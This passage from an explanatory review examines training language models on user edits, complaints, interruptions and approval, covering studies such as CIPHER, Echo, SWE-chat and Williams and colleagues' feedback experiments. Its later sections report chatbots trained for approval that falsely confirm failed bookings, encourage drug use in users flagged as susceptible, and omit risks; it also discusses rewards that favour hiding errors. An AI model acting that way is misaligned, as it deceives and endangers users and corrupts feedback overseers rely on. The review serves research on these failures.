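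Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing both the assistant and the user. The user's hidden preferences depended on the type of document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and use bullet points, while summaries of research papers had to read like tweets and include emojis. The simulated user first checked whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it didn't, because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens for the best variant of each method.

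| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the assistant | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single preference for all summaries was worse than using none, because the resulting style was wrong for most documents. CIPHER also sometimes mixed up the styles. By the end, it described the user's preference for film-review summaries as structured questions and answers "with Whimsical Clarity". The user had never wanted whimsy in those summaries, and the word also appears in CIPHER's descriptions for research papers.

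Gao and colleagues also had seven people compare 15 pairs of summaries for quality. In 11 pairs, most of the readers preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past examples. If the two methods were equally good, CIPHER would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. CIPHER won only about a quarter of its comparisons with summaries written from the true preference.

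### Imitation, pairs and cost compared

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, retrain the model and ask which of the three uses of an edit works best. They begin with theory. Let c(x, y) be the average edit cost of reply y to prompt x, and let π₀ be the model before training. They define the best model as:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β)

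This model favours replies that users edit little, and β sets how closely it stays to the original model. The formula measures quality only by how much users edit. If users never correct a certain false sentence, the formula doesn't penalise it, so nothing in this definition of the best model makes the sentence less likely.

The theory makes two assumptions about users. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user edits y into y′. The first assumption is:

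q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The first assumption is that users turn a worse text into a better one more often than the reverse, by a margin that depends on the difference in quality. The second is that users have at least probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible reply.

For imitation, Misra and colleagues prove that with enough data the model's shortfall is at most proportional to:

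(1 − γ) × distance between π₀ and π*

If users nearly always fix everything, γ is close to 1 and the shortfall is small. If they make only some of the changes they would like, the guarantee stays weak no matter how many edits the developer collects.

Training on preference pairs has no such limit, because each edit only has to improve the draft. But it needs more data when the original drafts cover few of the texts that the trained model might write. Training on the amount of editing needs the least data when that amount is easy to predict and the original model already writes good replies fairly often. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't determine which method will work best in a particular product.

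The experiments used tasks like those for CIPHER, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the drafts and Qwen3-32B playing the user. The training data contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A "strong" user made every change the hidden preference called for, while a "weak" user made only some of them each time. All trained models were tested with the strong user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by draft length for models trained on each user's edits.

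| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Live choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked as the theory predicts. It reduced editing by 43% when the training edits were complete and hardly at all when they were partial. Training on preference pairs reduced editing more than imitation did with the weak user, but with the strong user, the summaries needed more editing than before training. For emails, preference pairs worked better than imitation with both users.

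The live choice in the last row tries all three trained models on incoming tasks and increasingly uses the one whose outputs users have edited least. Its worst-case gap to the best method was the smallest, but only by 0.003, which means little with three runs of each experiment.

Models trained on pairs or on the combined loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 characters, so the scores partly reflect that cutoff. More importantly, they didn't train a model on cost, the use of edits that most directly rewards a model for avoiding them, because it was hard to implement. They measured only edit distance and left a study with people to future work.

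### Echo: imitating the code that users leave behind

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained the code completion in its assistant CodeBuddy to imitate the code that real users ended up with.

When the code completion tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. As long as both pieces stay in the file and the user keeps working between them, Echo treats the code there as unfinished. Once the user moves to another file or changes either piece, Echo treats that code as the user's final version. A language model then shortens it to the part the tool should have suggested at the time, and further checks remove invalid code and passwords. Echo trains the completion model to write the remaining code from the original context.

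Dong and colleagues treat the final code as the right answer, whether the user rewrote the suggestion or accepted it unchanged. They justify this by pointing out that programmers are responsible for the result. But if a programmer accepts a suggestion without reading it closely, the model's own output becomes its next training target. Dong and colleagues concede that the final version may be a "compromise", such as a quick hack, and want to detect this automatically in future.

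The main experiment trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, where results improved over five months as the team refined its method. A separate comparison covered users outside the company.

| Measure | Tencent Cloud | Outside users |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25.7% → 35.7% | 25.0% → 37.6% |
| Share of code that came from the tool | 35.2% → 38.3% | 36.1% → 40.6% |

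GitHub found that optimising for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' description of these measures as "un-gamifiable". JetBrains' filter raised acceptance while the share of code from completions fell. At Tencent both rose, so Echo did more than hide bad suggestions.

The tool may have hidden some suggestions, though. At Tencent Cloud, acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code that came from the tool rose by only 9%. If accepted suggestions stayed about the same length, the tool must have offered about 22% fewer suggestions for the same amount of code (1.09 / 1.39 ≈ 0.78). Otherwise, accepted suggestions may have become shorter. Dong and colleagues report neither the number of suggestions nor their length, but they trained the model to suggest nothing in some places, using one empty target for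 every ten that contained code. They kept the proportion low because a higher one made the tool suggest code too rarely.

The researchers don't describe randomly assigning users for either comparison in the table, so other changes may have contributed to the results. They also didn't test whether the accepted code was correct. In an offline test on Python, the model's output became more similar to reference code as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000, but similar code can still contain a bug.

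### Complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users often can't edit a reply, so they give feedback in their next message. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where people try out and compare models. In the WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, 30 of 34 second messages from users contained feedback on the previous reply, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25.

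These rates are probably higher than in chats generally, because earlier researchers had found feedback in all the LMSYS conversations and the definition of feedback is broad. Asking for a label on the y-axis of a plot counts as negative feedback, so a user who builds a chart step by step gives it at almost every turn.

Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of complaints other than a bad reply. Refusals were rare, at about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and under 1% in WildChat, and no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Requests that led to complaints were slightly worse written than average in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Liu and colleagues conclude that most complaints are about unsatisfactory answers. However, they used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints for this analysis, and its frequent mistakes could hide small differences.

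They then trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, by rewarding replies that drew praise and penalising those that drew complaints. This did not improve its score on the benchmark MT-Bench and lowered its score on another, WildBench. Next, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each original request using the user's complaint, and trained small models to imitate those answers. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate answers that GPT-4o-mini had written without seeing a complaint. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

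| Answers imitated | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew a complaint, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written for testing, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. Training on answers that took the complaint into account gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. The pattern was the same with LMSYS data, except that using the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench.

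Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The targeted training may help only on easier tasks, or WildBench requests may already be clear, so that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. The second explanation fits the training method, in which the model is given only the original request and must produce an answer that satisfies the user's later complaint. If someone asks for a recipe and then complains that it lacks calorie counts, the model learns to include calorie counts in recipes, whether or not the next user wants them.

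A developer could instead pair the reply that drew the complaint with the chatbot's next reply and mark the second as better. But the second reply often fails too. A reward model that accounted for the complaint scored the second reply higher in only 58% of cases in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat, so many of the pairs would mark the worse reply as better.

### Evaluative and directive signals

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of information in a user's reply. An *evaluative* signal shows how good the last action was, and a *directive* signal shows how it should have been different. "Thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, whereas "you should have checked the file first" is also directive. The system trains OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own devices, while they use it.

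After each user reply, a judge model votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward for a policy gradient. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge rewrites the correction as a short hint, and the agent's own model recomputes the probabilities in its answer with the hint in the prompt. Training moves the model towards the probabilities it assigns with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the user's next message in much the same way, but without boiling it down to a hint. The full objective adds the two parts:

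loss = evaluative loss + directive loss

A poor hint can change the probabilities sharply and make training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints, choose the one that agrees best with the words the model already considered likely, and limit how much any one word can affect training.

They tested the system with three simulated users who gave it school maths tasks. A student wanted homework answers without the bold text and numbered lists that might reveal the use of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!" None of them mentioned these wishes in their first message. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's wish in three consecutive sessions.

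| Method | Sessions, one model shared by all three users | Sessions, separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative signals only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signals only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0, a memory system without retraining | 14.5 | 15.1 |

A correction contains more information than a vote, but training on corrections alone was the slowest method. Wang and colleagues explain that usable corrections are scarcer because not every reply contains one, whereas the judge can vote on every turn it scores. Combining the signals worked best when the users shared a model. When each user's model was trained separately, the combination had no real advantage over Mem0, which stores notes about the user, much as CIPHER stores preferences.

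This test didn't measure whether the maths was right. An agent could satisfy the teaching assistant by padding its comments, and the teacher by writing "well done!" under a wrong solution. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues report gains in correct answers and completed tasks, but the signals there came from tools and known solutions instead of users.

Kongsilp, by contrast, recorded whether the shopping agent had actually bought the right thing. The study also used written corrections. When the judge counted an attempt as a failure, the agent tried again with the user's comment as a hint. If the judge accepted the second attempt, the agent trained on it without the hint, and on a preference pair that ranked it above the first.

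In one set-up, the agent judged its own work and could read the user's comments. Five such agents improved from about 15 points out of 100 to 52 in the first week, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. One agent trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Reading the comments didn't stop the self-judging agents from accepting their own failed attempts as training examples.

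Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, agents did worse when more of their lessons were failures (correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the agents started at about the same level. Of 20 agents with a separate judge that read the user's reaction, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended the two weeks with 3 points or fewer. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended with at least 28 points, and the one that ended lower never learned from anything.

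"Collapse" here means that the agents mostly stopped buying. They bought something in 19% of the test tasks before any training, and in only 4% after a collapse.

### Fewer edits without better text

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how training on edit distance can go wrong. Suppose an assistant writes half its emails in a plain style and half in a long, dense one. In both styles, 20% of emails contain a wrong detail that takes five words to fix. Users fix 90% of these mistakes in plain emails but only 30% in dense ones, where they are harder to spot and more tedious to put right. The average costs are:

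plain: 0.20 × 0.90 × 5 = 0.9 words

dense: 0.20 × 0.30 × 5 = 0.3 words

Suppose also that the model can't detect which of its details are wrong, so training can change only the style. With β = 0.3, the formula for π* raises the share of dense emails from 50% to 88%. Users then edit 38% fewer words, but the share of emails they send with a wrong detail rises from 8% to about 12.6%.

Imitation gives the dense style no such advantage. Users' final emails are still half plain and half dense, so the model keeps writing both equally often. But 8% of those emails contain a mistake that nobody fixed, and the model learns to imitate those too. Preference pairs don't reward the dense style for escaping edits either, because an unedited email produces a pair of identical texts, which provides no training signal. But three times as many corrections would come from plain emails as from dense ones, so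 the model would learn less about correcting dense emails, where users miss more mistakes.

The way a developer scores edits can add to the problem. Misra and colleagues divide edit distance by the length of the draft, so the twelve changes to the 21-word email to Sam score 0.57. If the draft had contained another 39 words that the user didn't bother to delete, the same changes would score 0.20.

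After training a model by imitation, developers can also reintroduce the incentive to avoid user edits. Misra and colleagues tested a method that chooses between models during deployment and favours whichever one users edit least, regardless of why they edit it less. Tencent adjusted Echo's mix of training examples partly based on online A/B tests, which can also favour versions that users correct less.

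None of these studies tested whether users leave more problems uncorrected as they get tired. Misra and colleagues came closest with their weak user, which made only some of the desired changes. Its edits made imitation almost useless for summaries, but it never grew more careless during a session, and it didn't take into account how tedious a change would be.

| Study | Whose edits or reactions | Quality measured apart from them |
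|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, plus a few people | Readers compared 15 pairs of summaries |
| Misra and colleagues | Two language models | None |
| Dong and colleagues | Programmers using CodeBuddy | Similarity to reference code |
| Liu and colleagues | Real users in chat logs | GPT-4's grades on two benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | A language model | None for the three simulated users |
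| Kongsilp | Simulated shoppers and customers | True outcome of each task |

Checking a random sample of untouched outputs would work here too, with a careful editor correcting drafts that users had sent unchanged.

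## What it means when users interrupt a coding agent

A developer could label a coding agent's work as bad when a user stops it mid-task, but it is unclear whether any company does this. Cursor's account of Composer's training, the providers' data policies and Anthropic's research on interruptions don't specifically mention training on such stops. Records of real sessions can still help show how accurate that label would be.

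### How often users stop or correct an agent

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to install a logging tool made by Entire.io. The tool saves the prompts, replies and tool calls in the project's public repository and links them to the code the developer then committed (saved to the project's history), so the researchers could tell which lines came from the agent and which from the person. The September 2026 version of the dataset covers more than 700 repositories and 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

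Interruptions are easy to count because they leave a marker in the log. To find milder objections, Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to check each prompt, along with the conversation before it, for corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports of failure ("it's still crashing"). They call all three pushback.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on another 45.7%. A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's response. In one session, a user asked for an update to the README file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word, so the agent was almost certainly at fault.

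These figures suggest that the lack of an interruption is not a reliable sign of good work. Out of 1,000 turns, users interrupt 45 and push back on 457 of the other 955. If a developer labelled all 955 as good, nearly half of the labels would be on work that the user then corrected, rejected or reported as broken.

The pushback figure is rough. The model agreed with human labellers about whether a prompt was pushback on 79% of the 100 prompts that people also labelled. The model was also instructed to count a change of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, so some of the 457 are probably changes of plan rather than complaints about the agent's work.

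### Practised users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

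Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to stop it midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a new user refuses permission, while an experienced user who has turned approvals off sees the deletion begin and presses stop. A developer who trained only on stops would penalise the agent for this mistake only in the second case.

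Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and users interrupt more when tasks are complex. Claude Code's default settings also steered beginners towards approving each action. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

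Stops partly reflect how people supervise the agent. Suppose a developer gives an interrupted turn a reward of −1 and any other turn 0. Work of the same quality could then average −0.05 from beginners and −0.09 from experienced users. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores to anything typical of experienced users' sessions, such as large projects or detailed requests. Meta's classifiers had a similar bias towards types of conversation in which users gave more thumbs-ups.

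The pattern may have shifted since the study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans by default no longer required users to approve each action. An automated classifier checks the actions instead. If beginners now supervise by interrupting, their interruption rate could rise without the model getting worse.

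### Why people stop an agent

For its study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude group 500,000 interruptions by the apparent reason.

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
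| To change the requirements | 5% |

The published list leaves out the remaining 32%. At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows) had little to do with poor work, and some of them happened because the agent had already helped enough. The largest group is ambiguous because it combines missing context, which may be the user's oversight, with corrections, which suggest that the agent made a mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from reading the sessions to check the classifications.

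Suppose a user asks an agent to add a search box to a website and stops it after five minutes.

| Reason for the stop | What the user does next | Fair label for the work so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is editing the wrong page | Repeats the request | Bad |
| The user forgot to say that the search must cover old posts | Adds the detail | None, unless the agent should have asked |
| The user now wants a menu instead | Makes a different request | None |
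| A colleague has already built the search box | Closes the session | None |

The user's next message will often settle which of these happened, unless the user simply closes the session.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies interruptions that come from a change in the request. The researchers took 165 tasks in which an agent uses websites, had a language model rewrite each request so that the user would need to amend it in a later message, and reviewed the results by hand. The later message can be an *addition* that supplies a missing detail, a *revision* that corrects a mistaken request, or a *retraction* that drops a condition. None of these covers a task that no longer matters, because every task in the benchmark still has to be finished.

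In one example, the agent is comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip starts at a place called Randyland. The agent has done nothing wrong up to that point. In the failed attempt, it then leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route, while in the successful one it changes the starting point and has the site recalculate the route. A developer could judge an agent more fairly on what it does after this kind of interruption than on what it did before.

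In another experiment, Zou and colleagues split the missing information across up to three interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, completed 5% of the tasks with no interruptions, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The test was designed to produce this rise, since each message contained something the agent needed. Real interruptions are often less useful, but these results show that more interruptions can lead to better work.

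Users also have good reasons to stop an agent before it has changed anything. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just after the agent presented a plan, although only 0.1% of all tool calls presented a plan. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent at this stage, before it writes any code. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take an action.

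A plan is useful partly because the user can reject it before the agent does much work. If a developer treats every stop as a sign of bad work, stops after plans could teach the agent to present fewer plans. Users would then have fewer chances to object early, and the interruption rate could fall even as the agent built more things users didn't want.

### Automated ratings of interrupted sessions

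A developer might try to find out which stops followed bad work by having a language model rate each session. Baumann and colleagues did something similar for SWE-chat, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score each session from 0 to 100. Most sessions (87.5%) scored at least 50. The researchers then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored between 2 and 15. The most common problems were that the agent did something unrelated to the request, or that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent could produce anything useful.

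Interrupted sessions have some of the lowest ratings, but these ratings are weak evidence that the agent worked badly, because the judge had instructions to treat an abrupt stop as negative and to "weigh the ending heavily". If the user in the search-box example closes the session because a colleague has finished the job, the rating could be very low even if the agent's first five minutes were faultless. The judge would probably mark the session down without that instruction too, because the agent never completed the request.

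The low ratings are therefore not independent evidence that the stops followed bad work. A developer who trained a reward model on the ratings would also be training it on the stops, perhaps without realising. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the ratings could help with reward modelling, but they advise against taking any of the automated labels at face value.

Some of the low scores are deserved. In one session that scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. A developer could separate such cases from harmless stops by showing the judge only the work done before the stop, without revealing that the user intervened. The developer could also let the judge abstain when there is too little to assess, as Kongsilp's later judge could.

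SWE-chat also misses some of the worst failures, because the logging tool doesn't save a session if the user abandons all the agent's output. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

### Do fewer overrides mean better work?

Users sometimes interrupt a coding agent less as its work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic notes that users were also giving Claude Code more autonomy, so better work may not fully explain the fall in interventions.

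Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, came closer to an experiment. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and had a language model play each user. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided these actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, using this score:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

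The score counts only messages sent after the opening request. Suppose the real user sent nine and two agents each meet 60% of the goals. An agent that needs four messages from the simulated user scores 0.60 × (9 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 1.2, while one that needs five scores 1.0. An agent can therefore score higher without doing better work. In a separate comparison of models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals, 65.3% and 65.1%, but Opus scored 81.6 and Sonnet 78.0, mainly because Opus needed fewer messages. Needing fewer messages saves users effort, but it doesn't mean the code is better. Kim and colleagues also assume that users accepted anything they didn't object to, though they concede that some users may have been dissatisfied without saying so.

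In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call *vibe coding*. Users committed 65.0% of the code the agent produced in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in collaborative sessions, where the person wrote more of the code. A developer who rewarded the agent for code that users kept would conclude that it did better work when people left the coding to it.

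The security results don't support that conclusion. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which scans for known insecure patterns, on the code before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, about 3.8 times the rate in commits written entirely by people (0.12) and 3.2 times the rate in collaborative commits (0.15). Any of these vulnerabilities that the user leaves in place is an uncorrected error.

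Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have kept more of the agent's code because it suited their needs better or because they checked it less closely. Users pushed back on about 46% of turns regardless of who wrote the code, so people who were vibe coding were still involved. But a user can complain several times about how a page looks without reading its code.

Observational data can't settle the matter because developers chose how to work. They may leave the coding to an agent on a small new project and write it themselves when a mistake would be expensive. The figures for kept code also cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits.

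The vulnerability rates also have weaknesses. Semgrep finds suspicious patterns, which attackers can't always exploit, and one rule about automation scripts produced a third of the findings. The rate across all commits was 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the added lines. If some of the other lines came from copied libraries or data files, which may contain few patterns that Semgrep recognises, code written by people would look safer than it was.

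An experiment with paid testers gives more direct evidence that overrides depend on attention. Anthropic describes a study in which 1,053 people worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, so the lower rate didn't mean the agent was behaving better. Anthropic published the result to support its switch to automated checks, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

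People may also let a choice stand because the agent has persuaded them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When analysts had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60% of cases. A developer who counted only overrides would have treated these switches as approval.

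## Simulated users and the GPT-4o update: training on approval

A model that persuades its users or conceals things from them will tend to get more thumbs-ups and fewer overrides. If a chatbot falsely tells someone that it has booked a table, that person may well approve of the reply, and has no reason to correct it or ask for another one. Experiments that train models on explicit feedback are therefore also evidence about interventions, though the two signals don't reward everything equally. A user has to like a reply to give it a thumbs-up, but only has to tolerate it to leave it alone, so training on approval probably rewards warmth and flattery more. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta AI were especially likely to put a heart on goodbyes.

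In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and rarely did anything harmful before the experiment.

### How the simulated users gave feedback

Another language model played the user. It was usually a second copy of Llama, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini standing in where Llama wasn't realistic enough. It read the conversation and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers took the probability p(k) that it assigned to each rating k and computed the average:

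reward = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

They then gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth. They had first asked the simulated user for an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the models simulating the user were bad at giving feedback sparingly.

The chatbot was trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. It makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. After each round, the updated chatbot held new conversations and the simulated users rated those, so the data were on-policy. The researchers repeated this until the reward stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within the first few rounds and grew more extreme after that.

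The conversations lasted one or two turns and began with about 128,000 different openings written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fell into four groups.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Replies that didn't mention an error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
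| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, once the user had made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To endorse even extreme views |

Problematic behaviour, judged mostly by GPT-4o-mini, increased in all four settings. It also increased when the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

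The third setting comes closest to persuasion. In Williams and colleagues' example, a transplant patient is unsure whether to skip a day of anti-rejection medication. The trained chatbot replies that one missed dose probably won't make a huge difference. The patient skips it and reports feeling wonderful, and the chatbot celebrates too. The chatbot's first message changes what the user does, which raises the rating of its second message. A reward that covers several turns credits the first message with both ratings.

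The researchers had decided in advance that users who made the harmful choice would enjoy it, which they admit is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the simulated users already wanted encouragement and had instructions to reward it, so the chatbot didn't need to persuade them.

### Hiding a failed booking

In one booking conversation, a user asks for a table for two at a rooftop restaurant on a Friday evening for an anniversary. The chatbot sends the request to the reservation system, which returns an error that the user can't see. The trained chatbot replies that it has "successfully booked a table" and wishes the couple a wonderful evening.

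The couple will find out at the restaurant, but training has already rewarded the reply. In the earlier formula for errors left standing, n is the chance that the user notices a wrong output, and here it is zero at the moment of rating. Even a careful user will miss an error they can't see. Kongsilp's simulated customers also couldn't see whether a flight had been cancelled, but the agents in that study didn't learn to hide anything. Here the simulated users had instructions to dislike errors, so an honest reply scored worse than a false one.

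Every booking in this set-up failed, so the chatbot couldn't earn approval by booking more reliably. The researchers also told the chatbot in its instructions that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. A real booking service would succeed most of the time, and training would reward that too. But when a booking failed, a false confirmation could still earn more approval than an honest apology if the user gave feedback before finding out.

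The chatbot also learned two less blatant ways to avoid the bad rating. It questioned whether the user should make the booking at all, or it asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried.

### Singling out susceptible users

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot about gambling presumably don't reward it for telling them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which were presented as coming from earlier conversations. The notes on susceptible users included traits such as depending too much on the chatbot's advice.

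Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the other 98%. The amount of harm to susceptible users hardly depended on how common they were.

One comparison uses a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users. A restaurant owner who has gone three days without methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week. If his notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it tells him to take the drug. If the notes instead describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, and nothing else changes, it suggests exercise or meditation.

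Some invented numbers show when singling people out pays. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 5 points higher than a warning, and everyone else rates it 5 points lower. If q is the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything the chatbot has read, encouragement changes the expected rating by:

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5

Encouragement raises the expected reward only if q is above 50%. When half of all users are susceptible, even a weak clue can raise q above 50%. When only 2% are susceptible, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest (0.98/0.02 = 49). The notes could easily be that distinctive because the researchers had asked for notes that implied gullibility or dependence.

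Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with equal numbers of each kind of user. In one version, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this clue faster than it had learned to exploit the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it takes longer to discover what the user rewards.

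In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users were susceptible, so it was often worth guessing that a user was susceptible even when the chatbot was uncertain. These follow-ups don't show what happens when susceptible users are both rare and hard to identify.

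In a blog post about the experiments, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users in the data may matter more than their share. A model can learn about Paris, for example, even if only a tiny part of its training data mentions the city. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) similarly reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's replies to everyone. The attackers chose their ratings to cause harm, while the simulated therapy users only rewarded what they wanted to hear.

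### Safety data and a filtering judge

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing public examples of harmless and harmful replies into every round of training. Even when data released by Anthropic made up most of the mixture, harm fell only slightly, and only in some settings.

They then had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried five versions of the filter, including one with a longer list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. The filters helped somewhat in some settings but failed in two ways.

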